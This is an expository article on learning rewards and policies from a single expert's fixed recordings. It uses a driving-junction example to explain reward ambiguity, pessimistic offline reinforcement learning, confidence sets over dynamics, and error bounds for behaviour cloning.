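# Pessimism and confidence sets over dynamics in learning from a single expert

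## What one expert's recorded behaviour can and cannot show

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the goal as a reward, which is a number for every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Imitation learning copies an agent's behaviour without inferring a reward. Both inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning start from demonstrations by an expert, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, and assume the expert's choices are good.

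Often the learner has only a fixed set of recordings of a single expert, and can neither experiment nor ask questions. The recordings show what happened after the expert's choices, but not what would have happened if the expert had chosen differently. Without some knowledge of those alternatives, the learner cannot say why the expert's choices were better. Pessimistic methods therefore judge each plan or conclusion against the least favourable environment that the data allow.

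### A decision process without a reward

Theorists usually model the situation as a finite-horizon Markov decision process without reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a horizon $H$ (the number of decisions to make), a distribution over starting states, and the dynamics. The dynamics, or transition model, are the probabilities $p_h(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, action and stage. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each state and stage.

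Adding a reward function $r$, with a number $r_h(s,a)$ for each state, action and stage, makes it possible to score policies. The value function is the total reward that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_h(s_h,a_h) + \dots + r_H(s_H,a_H) \mid s_h = s\right].$$

The Q-function is the same total when the agent first takes some action $a$, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards:

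$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\pi(s').$$

A policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected total reward from the start. One checks this by comparing the Q-values of actions, including actions the policy never takes, and each Q-value depends on where its action leads.

Take a driver at a junction. There are two stages. At the first, the driver chooses between the main road and a shortcut. At the second, the driver is either on time or late and collects a final reward. The main road pays 0 now and always arrives on time. The shortcut pays $x$ now, for the view or the saved toll perhaps ($x$ is negative if the road is unpleasant), and arrives on time with probability $q$. Being on time is worth 1 and being late is worth 0. The expert takes the main road in every recording. The two Q-values at the junction are

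$$Q(\text{main}) = 0 + 1 = 1, \qquad Q(\text{shortcut}) = x + q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0 = x + q.$$

The main road is optimal when $1 \geq x + q$, so a reward explains the expert's choice exactly when $x \leq 1 - q$. If the true $q$ is 0.4, the limit on $x$ is 0.6. A driver who values the shortcut at 0.5 is right to stay on the main road, since $0.5 + 0.4 < 1$. The two roads tie at $x = 0.6$, and at $x = 0.7$ the main road is a mistake.

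### Copying the expert or explaining the expert

The simplest imitation method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to pick the expert's action in each recorded state. At the junction it correctly returns "take the main road" without estimating $x$ or $q$.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also used driving to argue for learning the reward. A driver on a highway trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights. Retracing a demonstrated route does not work either, because the traffic is different each time. They held that a reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, add that a recovered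 reward helps to explain the expert's decisions and lets a learner train for the same task in a different environment. A cloned policy does neither. If the council repairs the shortcut and $q$ rises to 0.7, the clone stays on the main road, while a learner who knew that $x$ was 0.5 would change route.

Matching the expert's performance in the same environment does not require knowing the true reward, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm shows. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just collided" or "is in the middle lane". The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals. Their algorithm repeatedly finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights separate the expert from the collected policies by more than a small margin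 $\epsilon$. Some mixture of these policies then matches the expert's feature totals to within $\epsilon$, so its value is at most about $\epsilon$ below the expert's under any admissible weights, including the expert's own, even though the weights found along the way may be wrong. But to compute the best policies, Abbeel and Ng take the dynamics as given. Explaining the expert's behaviour or transferring it to a different environment also requires the reward itself, which the behaviour does not determine.

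### Why many rewards fit

The simplest reward that fits any expert's behaviour is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the behaviour "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue in all the cases for which they derive algorithms. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward. They also point out that an agent with no preferences may behave in any way, including as if it had strong ones. A method guaranteed to recognise the indifferent agent would therefore misjudge an agent with strong preferences that behaved the same way.

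Ng and Russell also characterised the full set of fitting rewards, and a short derivation gives the formula. Suppose that the expert's policy is optimal under $r$, with value function $V$. For each action let $\zeta_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - Q_h(s,a)$ be the shortfall, the amount by which that action is worse than following the expert. It is zero for the actions the expert takes and at least zero for the rest. Substituting the definition of the Q-function and rearranging gives

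$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s'|s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - \zeta_h(s,a).$$

Conversely, for any function $V$ that is zero after the last stage and any non-negative $\zeta$ that is zero on the expert's actions, the formula gives a reward under which the expert is optimal. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) restate the result in this form in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* In the junction example, $V$ is 1 at the start, 1 when on time and 0 when late, so the formula for the shortcut gives $x = 1 - q - \zeta$, which is the limit found above with $\zeta$ as the slack.

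We could learn $q$ by observing people who take the shortcut, but no amount of observation on this road would reveal $\zeta$, because a driver who barely prefers the main road and a driver who loathes the shortcut leave identical recordings. Metelli and colleagues make the same point that watching an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse the others are.

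The freedom to choose $V$ adds further ambiguity, which the junction example hides by fixing the rewards for arriving on time and late. Changing $V$ moves reward between stages without changing which policy is best, which is called potential shaping. For example, if the reward for arriving on time rises to 2 and the main road gives an immediate reward of $-1$, the main road's total is still 1. To preserve the comparison, the shortcut's immediate reward must fall by the expected increase in the arrival reward, $1 \times q = 0.4$. Whether a reward explains the expert therefore depends partly on the dynamics. A learner who believed that $q$ was 0.2 would subtract only 0.2. With an original $x$ of 0.5, the shortcut's total would then be $0.3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.1$, more than the main road's 1, and the altered reward would no longer explain the expert's choice.

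Some of the ambiguity goes away if the expert is not perfectly consistent. In entropy-regularised models, the expert mixes actions, taking better ones more often according to a fixed function of their Q-values. The frequencies therefore reveal how far each action's Q-value falls below the best. But they don't determine the value function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that for any observed policy of this type and any choice of value function, some reward fits both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for much more general state and action spaces. For a fixed start and fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in places the expert reaches with probability zero.

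### The feasible reward set

For two decades the usual response was to add a rule for choosing one reward. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards under which the expert's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. At the junction, where $x$ can range from $-1$ to 1, that rule by itself selects $x = -1$, which implies that the expert strongly dislikes the shortcut, though nothing in the recordings supports this. Other rules select other rewards, and an error in the final answer may come from the rule or from the data.

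Metelli and colleagues instead proposed studying the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the expert's policy optimal in the true environment. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) describes it as the set of all the objectives the expert may be pursuing, and adds that infinitely many rewards remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. If the expert is optimal, the true reward is in the set. For the junction, with only $x$ unknown, the set contains every $x$ up to 0.6.

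Zhao and colleagues justify the change of target by noting that finding one feasible reward is trivial, because a reward of zero is feasible. A learner can, however, get the set of all feasible rewards right or wrong. By studying the set, Metelli and colleagues could show how errors in the estimated dynamics and policy carry over into the rewards, regardless of the rule later used to pick one. For a deterministic expert whose actions the learner has identified, each feasible reward has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most the error in the expected next value. At the junction, that error is the error in $q$, so a learner who estimates $q$ at 0.5 also places the limit on $x$ at 0.5, and both are off by 0.1.

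Outside this line of work, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) takes a similar approach, borrowed from econometrics. It describes the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, whereas the common practice is to add assumptions until only one reward is left. The drawback is that anyone who wants to train a policy must still choose a reward from the remaining set, and the choice is safe only as far as the set is correct.

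### Beyond the recordings

A record of one expert in one environment contains no data on states the expert never visited, actions the expert never took, or environments with other dynamics.

The expert is never late, so the junction has a state that the expert never visits, and behaviour cloning has no example to copy there. The effect on the feasible set depends on how the set is defined. Metelli and colleagues required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, reachable or not, which a learner cannot verify for states that appear in no recording. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest total reward from the starting distribution. Under this definition, it doesn't matter what the expert would do in states it never reaches. A learner that trains on such a reward in the same environment, and breaks ties in the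 expert's favour, never reaches those states either. But the rewards in unvisited states still matter, because an action the expert didn't take may lead there. If being late were worth 0.5 to the driver instead of 0, the shortcut would be worth more, and the limit on $x$ would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

Rewards that explain the recordings equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. With $q = 0.4$, both $x = 0.1$ and $x = 0.5$ explain the expert's behaviour. In a city where the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.7, the shortcut is worth 0.8 under the first reward, so the driver stays on the main road. Under the second it is worth 1.2, so the driver takes the shortcut. Metelli and colleagues addressed this difficulty by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one, and they considered this assumption unavoidable in their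 setting. It is a strong assumption, because at the junction it holds only if the shortcut is no more reliable in the new city than in the old one.

The alternative is to watch the same expert under several dynamics, which a learner with an archive from only one environment cannot do. An expert who takes the main road when $q$ is 0.4 and the shortcut when $q$ is 0.7 must have an $x$ between 0.3 and 0.6. For entropy-regularised experts, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* shows that sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to select the dynamics when observations are limited.

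Actions the expert never took cause trouble even when the environment stays the same. To decide whether a reward is feasible, the learner must compare the expert's action with every alternative, so it needs the dynamics of actions that appear in no recording. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) stress that more data of the same type do not help, because even with infinitely many samples a learner finds out nothing about the transitions of state-action pairs that the data never visit.

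In the junction example, every recording reads "junction, main road, on time". Given the expert's choice, the probability of this recording is 1 for every value of $q$, so even a thousand recordings do not help distinguish between values of $q$. The expert presumably knows the shortcut, so the choice itself implies that $x + q$ is at most 1. A learner who knew $x$ could turn that into a bound on $q$, but $x$ is what the learner is trying to find, and for every $q$ between 0 and 1 some $x$ satisfies the inequality. The recordings are therefore consistent with any value of the limit $1 - q$ from 0 to 1. More recordings of the expert would not narrow this range, but a single recorded trip down the shortcut, by anyone, would give some information about $q$.

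## The pessimism principle in learning from fixed data

Much of the theory of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed set of recordings and must find a policy that earns a high reward. The learner knows the reward or sees it in the recordings, so the main difficulty is the dynamics. The recordings may come from good or bad drivers. Suppose the driver at the junction values the shortcut at $x = 0.5$, so it beats the main road only if $q$ exceeds 0.5. The true $q$ is still 0.4, but the learner has to estimate it from the trips of a few other people who have tried the shortcut.

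### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The obvious method is to estimate the value of every option and take the highest, but the highest estimate is usually too high by chance, even though each estimate is right on average. Suppose four people have tried the shortcut and three arrived on time. The learner estimates $q$ at 0.75 and the shortcut's total at 1.25, and wrongly leaves the main road. When $q$ is 0.4, at least three of four drivers arrive on time about 18% of the time. With ten such shortcuts, each with four recorded trips, at least one would look better than the main road about 86% of the time.

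Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a "spurious correlation", because the estimation errors and the chosen policy both depend on the same data. They illustrate it with a bandit, a problem with one state and one decision in which each action, or arm, gives a noisy reward. If the noise has variance 1, the average of $N$ trials has an error with variance $1/N$. When every arm's true value is zero, a learner that picks the arm with the highest average overestimates it by the largest of these errors, which can be large if even one arm was tried only once. The problem is worse with more stages, because it is harder for the data to cover every state and action often enough.

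The remedy is to rank the options by a lower confidence bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent observations between 0 and 1 lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. The learner needs this to hold for all eleven roads at once, so it sets $\delta = 0.05/11$ for each road. The probability that any bound fails is then at most the sum of these, 0.05 (the union bound). The margin is 0.87 for a road with four trips and 0.055 for the main road, which has a thousand. A shortcut on which all four drivers arrived on time therefore scores $0.5 + 1 - 0.87 = 0.63$, against 0.945 for the main road, where all thousand trips were on time.

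Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof that this works in general. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of an arm and $R^-(a)$ its lower bound. Let $a^*$ be the best arm and $\hat a$ the arm with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are valid, then

$$R(a^*) - R(\hat a) \;\leq\; R(a^*) - R^-(\hat a) \;\leq\; R(a^*) - R^-(a^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the value of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound, and the second because no arm has a higher lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best arm, which is 0.055 at the junction, however poorly the data cover the other arms.

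Caution can also make a learner miss a better route. If one of the shortcuts really had a $q$ of 0.7, its value would be 1.2, but a cautious learner with four recorded trips would not choose it. With 70% of drivers arriving on time, the shortcut's lower bound would overtake the main road's after about 47 trips.

Algorithms that can collect new data often add the margin as a bonus instead. An optimistic learner tries the uncertain option, and if the result is disappointing, the new data correct its estimate. Fixed data allow no such correction, so Jin and colleagues subtract the margin.

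### Subtracting a penalty at every stage

When there are several decisions, an overestimate at a late stage also inflates the value of every earlier action that leads there. Jin and colleagues deal with this in an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts after the last stage with $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards, computing for each state and action

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat p_h(s'|s,a)\, \hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

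$\hat p$ is the estimated dynamics and $\Gamma$ is the penalty. Without the penalty, this is the ordinary Bellman backup, which computes the value of an action from the values at the next stage. Jin and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and their algorithm clips each $\hat Q_h$ between zero and the largest total reward still obtainable.

The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of the backup at every state, action and stage. For finite sets of $S$ states and $A$ actions, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses

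$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \frac{C H \log(HSA/\delta)}{\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain that action in that state. Pairs that the data never contain get the same penalty as pairs with one visit. The penalties accumulate on the way back. An action that leads to poorly recorded states scores low even if its own outcomes are well recorded, because the values of those states have already been reduced.

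Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The factor of 2 arises because the estimated backup may already be too low by $\Gamma$ before the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma$. The expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the true environment, so large penalties elsewhere do not weaken the guarantee. The remaining uncertainty is unavoidable. Jin and colleagues show that, when the rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on their worst-case bound by more than factors of the horizon and the number of features.

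### Planning against a set of models

A learner can also keep a set of complete transition models and judge each policy by its value under the model where it does worst. Earlier work on robust Markov decision processes studied this kind of planning with sets of models given in advance, but in offline learning the learner has to build the set from the data.

One standard construction starts from the observed frequencies. If the data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$ a total of $N_h(s,a)$ times, then $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$ is the fraction of those visits that led to $s'$. The confidence set contains every model whose probabilities satisfy

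$$\sum_{s'} \left| p_h(s'|s,a) - \hat p_h(s'|s,a) \right| \leq \beta_h(s,a)$$

for every state, action and stage. The sum is the L1 distance between the two distributions, so each pair gets an L1 ball of radius $\beta$ around its observed frequencies.

The radius follows from Hoeffding's inequality, assuming independent trajectories from a fixed policy. The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the frequencies overstate the probability of any group of next states. For one group, the chance of an overstatement greater than $t$ is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$. There are $2^S$ groups and $HSA$ combinations of stage, state and action, so by the union bound the chance of any such overstatement is at most $HSA \cdot 2^S e^{-2Nt^2}$, when $N$ is the same for all of them. Allowing each combination an equal share of the total failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $2t$ gives

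$$\beta_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_h(s,a)} \log\frac{2^S HSA}{\delta}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of visits halves the radius. The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so with very few or no visits, the set contains every distribution.

The shortcut has only two outcomes, on time and late, so the L1 distance is twice the error in $q$ and the ball is an interval. If 100 people have taken the shortcut, 40 of them arrived on time, and $q$ is the only unknown, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If nobody has taken it, as for a learner with only the expert's recordings, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

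Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use a related set. They start with a class of candidate models, find the one under which the data are most likely, and keep all the candidates whose average squared distance from it, over the recorded states and actions, is small. Because this limits an average and does not treat each pair separately, it also works for problems too large for a table of counts. The learner then chooses

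$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\, V_p^{\pi},$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the confidence set and $V_p^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from the start under model $p$.

If the set contains the true model, the inner minimum is a valid lower bound on the true value of every policy at once. As in the bandit case, the chosen policy's value then falls short of any other policy's by at most the amount by which the minimum underestimates that other policy's value. More generally, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever holds under every model in the set also holds in the true environment. The L1 set restricts only the dynamics, so it stays valid for any reward, including one that is unknown or that the learner picks after seeing the data. A set can contain the true model and still be uninformative, as with the set of all possible models, which gives lower bounds that are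 usually too low to be useful.

### Why one good policy is enough

Concentrability measures how well a dataset covers a policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho(s,a)$ the share of the data with that state and action. Then

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)}.$$

If 1% of the recorded drivers took the shortcut and the rest took the main road, $C_\pi$ is 100 for the policy "always take the shortcut" and about 1.01 for "always take the main road". If one expert generated all the data, $C_\pi$ is 1 for the expert's own policy and infinite for any policy that ever does something the expert never does.

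Uehara and Sun work with an unlimited horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks the weight of rewards at each step, so that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon. With $n$ recorded transitions in a problem with finitely many states and actions, they prove that for every comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$V^{\pi_c} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\leq\; \frac{c}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi_c}\, S^2 A \,\log(c' n S A/\delta)}{n}},$$

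where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, a comparison policy with a $C_\pi$ of 100 needs a hundred times as much data for the same bound as one with a $C_\pi$ of 1. The bound holds for all comparison policies simultaneously. If the data miss the optimal policy, the learner is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

Without pessimism, the corresponding bound in Jiang and Xie's survey depends on the largest $C_\pi$ of any policy the learner might choose, because overestimating any of them can mislead it. They give the example of a branching tree, where every sequence of decisions leads to a different state. With $A$ actions and $H$ decisions there are $A^H$ paths, and no dataset can give every path more than a $1/A^H$ share of its final decisions, so some policy has a $C_\pi$ of at least $A^H$. With two actions and twenty decisions, that is over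 a million. A pessimistic learner needs good data on only one good path. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes coverage of a single optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can accurately learn the optimal value.

Knowledge about the environment can reduce the requirement further. Uehara and Sun replace $C_\pi$ with the largest ratio, over all candidate models, of a model's average squared error along the policy's path to its average squared error on the data. This ratio is never larger than $C_\pi$. If every candidate gives the shortcut and a neighbouring lane the same chance of delay, trips down the lane are evidence about the shortcut, and the ratio can be small even when nobody has taken the shortcut. But the result requires the candidates to include the true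 dynamics. If the lane and the shortcut actually have different chances of delay, the learner may be confident about the shortcut despite having no data on it.

### Where the guarantees stop

When there are too many states to count visits to each, the learner must generalise from recorded states to similar ones, and good coverage alone is no longer enough. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) collects the known results. Covering one good policy is enough when the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. It is not enough if the only other assumption is that the learner's functions can represent the value function of a single policy, because some such problems need an impractically large amount of data. How the data were collected also matters. If the data cover every policy and the functions can represent the value of every policy, learning is feasible from complete trajectories, but for some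 problems it is infeasible from separate transitions drawn from an arbitrary distribution.

Practical algorithms also depart from the theory. According to Jiang and Xie, finding a policy's worst-case value is a difficult optimisation problem with neural networks, and reliable penalties for each state and action are hard to compute outside linear models. A common substitute computes the penalty from a network's last layer, as if its features were fixed and known, but the guarantee no longer holds. Other algorithms penalise a policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from those in the data. Jiang and Xie consider the usual logarithmic penalty weak because the ratio of the probabilities can grow exponentially while its logarithm grows only linearly.

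No algorithm can make up for missing data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that when concentrability is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. Steier also notes that offline learning remains poorly understood when the model class excludes the truth.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Even with a valid confidence set, the learner must decide what to be pessimistic about. The policy above maximises the worst-case return. Another option is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for whichever model is true:

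$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \left( V_p^{\pi^*_p} - V_p^{\pi} \right).$$

Here $\pi^*_p$ is the optimal policy under model $p$. If the learner knew the model, the two aims would coincide, because the best policy's value would be a fixed number. Jiang and Xie use a bandit example to show that the aims can differ when the model is uncertain.

The junction with a single shortcut and four trips, three of them on time, is a similar example. Hoeffding's inequality puts $q$ between 0.07 and 1 with 95% confidence, so the shortcut is worth between 0.57 and 1.5. If the learner knows that the main road is worth exactly 1, the main road has the better worst-case return, 1 against 0.57. But the shortcut has the smaller worst-case regret of the two roads, because a driver who takes it can lose at most 0.43, if $q$ is 0.07, while a driver who stays on the main road could miss out on 0.5, if $q$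 is 1. Taking the shortcut at random 54% of the time would limit the expected regret to 0.23 in either case.

Neither criterion is better in every environment. At the true value of $q$, 0.4, taking the shortcut loses 0.1, but if $q$ were 0.7, staying on the main road would lose 0.2. Jiang and Xie treat the choice between the criteria as a matter of preference. A learner that minimises regret accepts some risk of a low return to avoid missing a large gain, so here it takes the shortcut, which looked good by luck.

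They also describe an objective that maximises the worst-case improvement over a fixed reference policy. Keeping the reference policy gives zero improvement under every model, so the chosen policy cannot do worse than the reference if the true model is in the set. When the reference is the policy that generated the data, the data cover it automatically. With the main road as the reference, the driver at the junction would take the shortcut only if the lower bound on $q$ exceeded 0.5.

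## Imitating the expert where the records run out

Pessimistic planning needs a reward, and an imitator has none. It can still try to do as well as the expert, whatever the expert values, by taking the same actions. Behaviour cloning does this well for a single decision. Over many decisions in a row, though, a small copying error can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where the recordings do not show what to do.

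### How small errors compound

Suppose the driver's commute has 100 junctions. The expert stays on the main road at all of them and earns a reward of 1 at each. A clone has learned to do the same, except that at each junction on the main road it turns off by mistake with probability 0.001. It has no recordings from the side streets, so it never gets back and earns nothing more. Its expected loss is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each mistake lost only the reward at the junction where it happened. Doubling the commute to 200 junctions raises the expected loss to 18.8, nearly four times as much.

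In general, let $\epsilon$ be the probability of a mistake at each stage while the clone is still on the expert's path. The first mistake happens at stage $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and at worst it costs that stage and all the later ones. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \;\leq\; \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{H}(H-t+1) \;=\; \frac{\epsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

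Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss of a clone of a deterministic expert is at most of the order of $\min(H, \epsilon H^2)$, where $H$ is the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this bound in terms of the clone's first mistake. The second term contains $H^2$ because a longer episode gives the clone more chances to make that mistake and leaves more to lose afterwards.

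The argument relies on one mistake ruining the rest of the trip. If every side street led straight back to the main road, a mistake would add much less loss, but the clone would still have to learn to take the road back, which the expert never demonstrates. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner drives and the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reaches, so the learner also collects examples from the side streets. If one wrong action adds at most $\mu$ to the loss when the expert drives from then on, the total loss grows in proportion to $\mu H$ instead of $H^2$. However, DAgger needs an expert who is available to answer questions, and $\mu$ can be as large as $H$.

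### Counting trips instead of junctions

The quadratic bound treats $\epsilon$ as given, but $\epsilon$ depends on the number of recordings. Suppose the learner has $n$ recorded trips and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. By standard supervised learning theory, $\epsilon$ is at most of order $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, so the loss is at most of order $H^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The quadratic bound and the bound on $\epsilon$ are each tight for some problems, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that combining them can greatly overestimate the loss.

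The bound uses the probability $\rho$ that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a trip. A trip without a disagreement adds no loss, and a trip with one adds at most $H$, so the expected loss is at most $H\rho$. The probability is the same whether the expert or the clone drives, because the two follow the same route until they first disagree.

The recordings limit $\rho$ directly, which is simple to show when no candidate randomises. A candidate that disagrees with the expert on a share $\rho$ of trips matches all $n$ recorded trips with probability $(1-\rho)^n \leq e^{-\rho n}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that matches all the recordings has $\rho \leq \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recorded trips and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.01, so the clone loses at most about 1 on a commute of 100 junctions.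 The older formula gives a loss of about 50 if the error rate per junction is the same 0.01.

To include candidates that randomise, Foster and colleagues choose the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic loss $\sum \log(1/\pi_h(a_h|s_h))$ over the data. Practitioners already train most clones this way. For a deterministic expert with policy $\pi_E$, the result satisfies

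$$V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\leq\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest total reward a trip can earn. If every junction pays up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If only the arrival pays, the horizon drops out altogether. The expert need not be optimal.

The improvement depends on the set of candidates, $\Pi$. If the clone applies one rule at every junction, the size of $\Pi$ need not grow with the length of the trip. If it learns a separate rule for each junction, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the quadratic dependence returns. In general, no method that uses only recordings can avoid this dependence. The set must also contain the expert's policy. If the best candidate still errs at a rate of $\epsilon_0$ per stage, the bound for the classical method that minimises the number of mistakes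 gains a term of order $RH\epsilon_0$ that more data cannot remove. For the logarithmic loss, Foster and colleagues recover a horizon-free bound only under a stricter measure of the candidates' distance from the expert.

An expert that randomises its actions is harder to copy. The guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories. When there is reward at every stage, some problems require on the order of $H^2$ trajectories even with only two candidate policies, and being able to query the expert during learning does not remove this worst case.

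Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other networks. When rewards were scaled to keep the expert's total the same, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the reward the imitator lost relative to the expert, either for a simulated walking robot or for the Atari game BeamRider. The loss did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as the sequences get longer. The imitator always had the same architecture as the expert, so the expert was among the policies it could represent. This isn't guaranteed when the expert is a human driver.

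These results bound how often a clone strays, but they do not help it recover. To recover, the learner needs information about where actions lead.

### Using recordings of worse drivers

Other people's trips show where the roads go, even if those people drive badly. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, combine a small set of the expert's state-action pairs with a large set of transitions from another policy, which may be much worse. Neither set includes rewards. Their method, MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data), fits a dynamics model $\hat p$ to the transitions and computes a penalty $b(s,a)$ that is large where the model is uncertain. It then looks for a policy that, inside the model, visits states and actions about as often as the expert does:

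$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \left( \bar f(\pi) + \bar b(\pi) - \bar f_E \right).$$

Here $\bar f(\pi)$ and $\bar b(\pi)$ are the averages of $f$ and of the penalty over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits in the model, and $\bar f_E$ is the average of $f$ over the expert data. Each $f$ is a candidate cost function with values between 0 and 1, and the maximum selects the one that makes the policy look worst relative to the expert. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains the expert's true cost, a policy that compares well with the expert under every $f$ also does so under the true cost.

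The penalty is $H\min(\sigma(s,a),2)$, where $\sigma$ bounds the L1 distance between the fitted and true next-state distributions. The factor $H$ appears because the remaining cost is at most $H$, so an error of $\sigma$ changes the expected remaining cost by at most $H\sigma$.

Suppose the expert data include junctions 1, 3 and 4 of the commute but not junction 2. Behaviour cloning has no example to copy there. If other drivers' trips show that only the main road leads from junction 2 to junction 3, a learner that matches the expert's visits to junction 3 will take the main road. The learner avoids side streets that nobody recorded because they carry a large penalty.

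The coverage assumption is that the other drivers' data include everything the expert does, so that the expert's concentrability in those data, $C_{\pi_E}$, is finite. Under this assumption, and if the candidate models, policies and costs include the true ones, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\right] \;+\; 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2n_E}}$$

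with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $n_E$ is the number of expert pairs. As in Jin and colleagues' result for known rewards, only uncertainty along the expert's path counts. With finitely many states and actions and $n_o$ transitions from the other policy, the first term shrinks like $H^2\sqrt{C_{\pi_E}S^2A/n_o}$, apart from logarithms and a term that shrinks faster.

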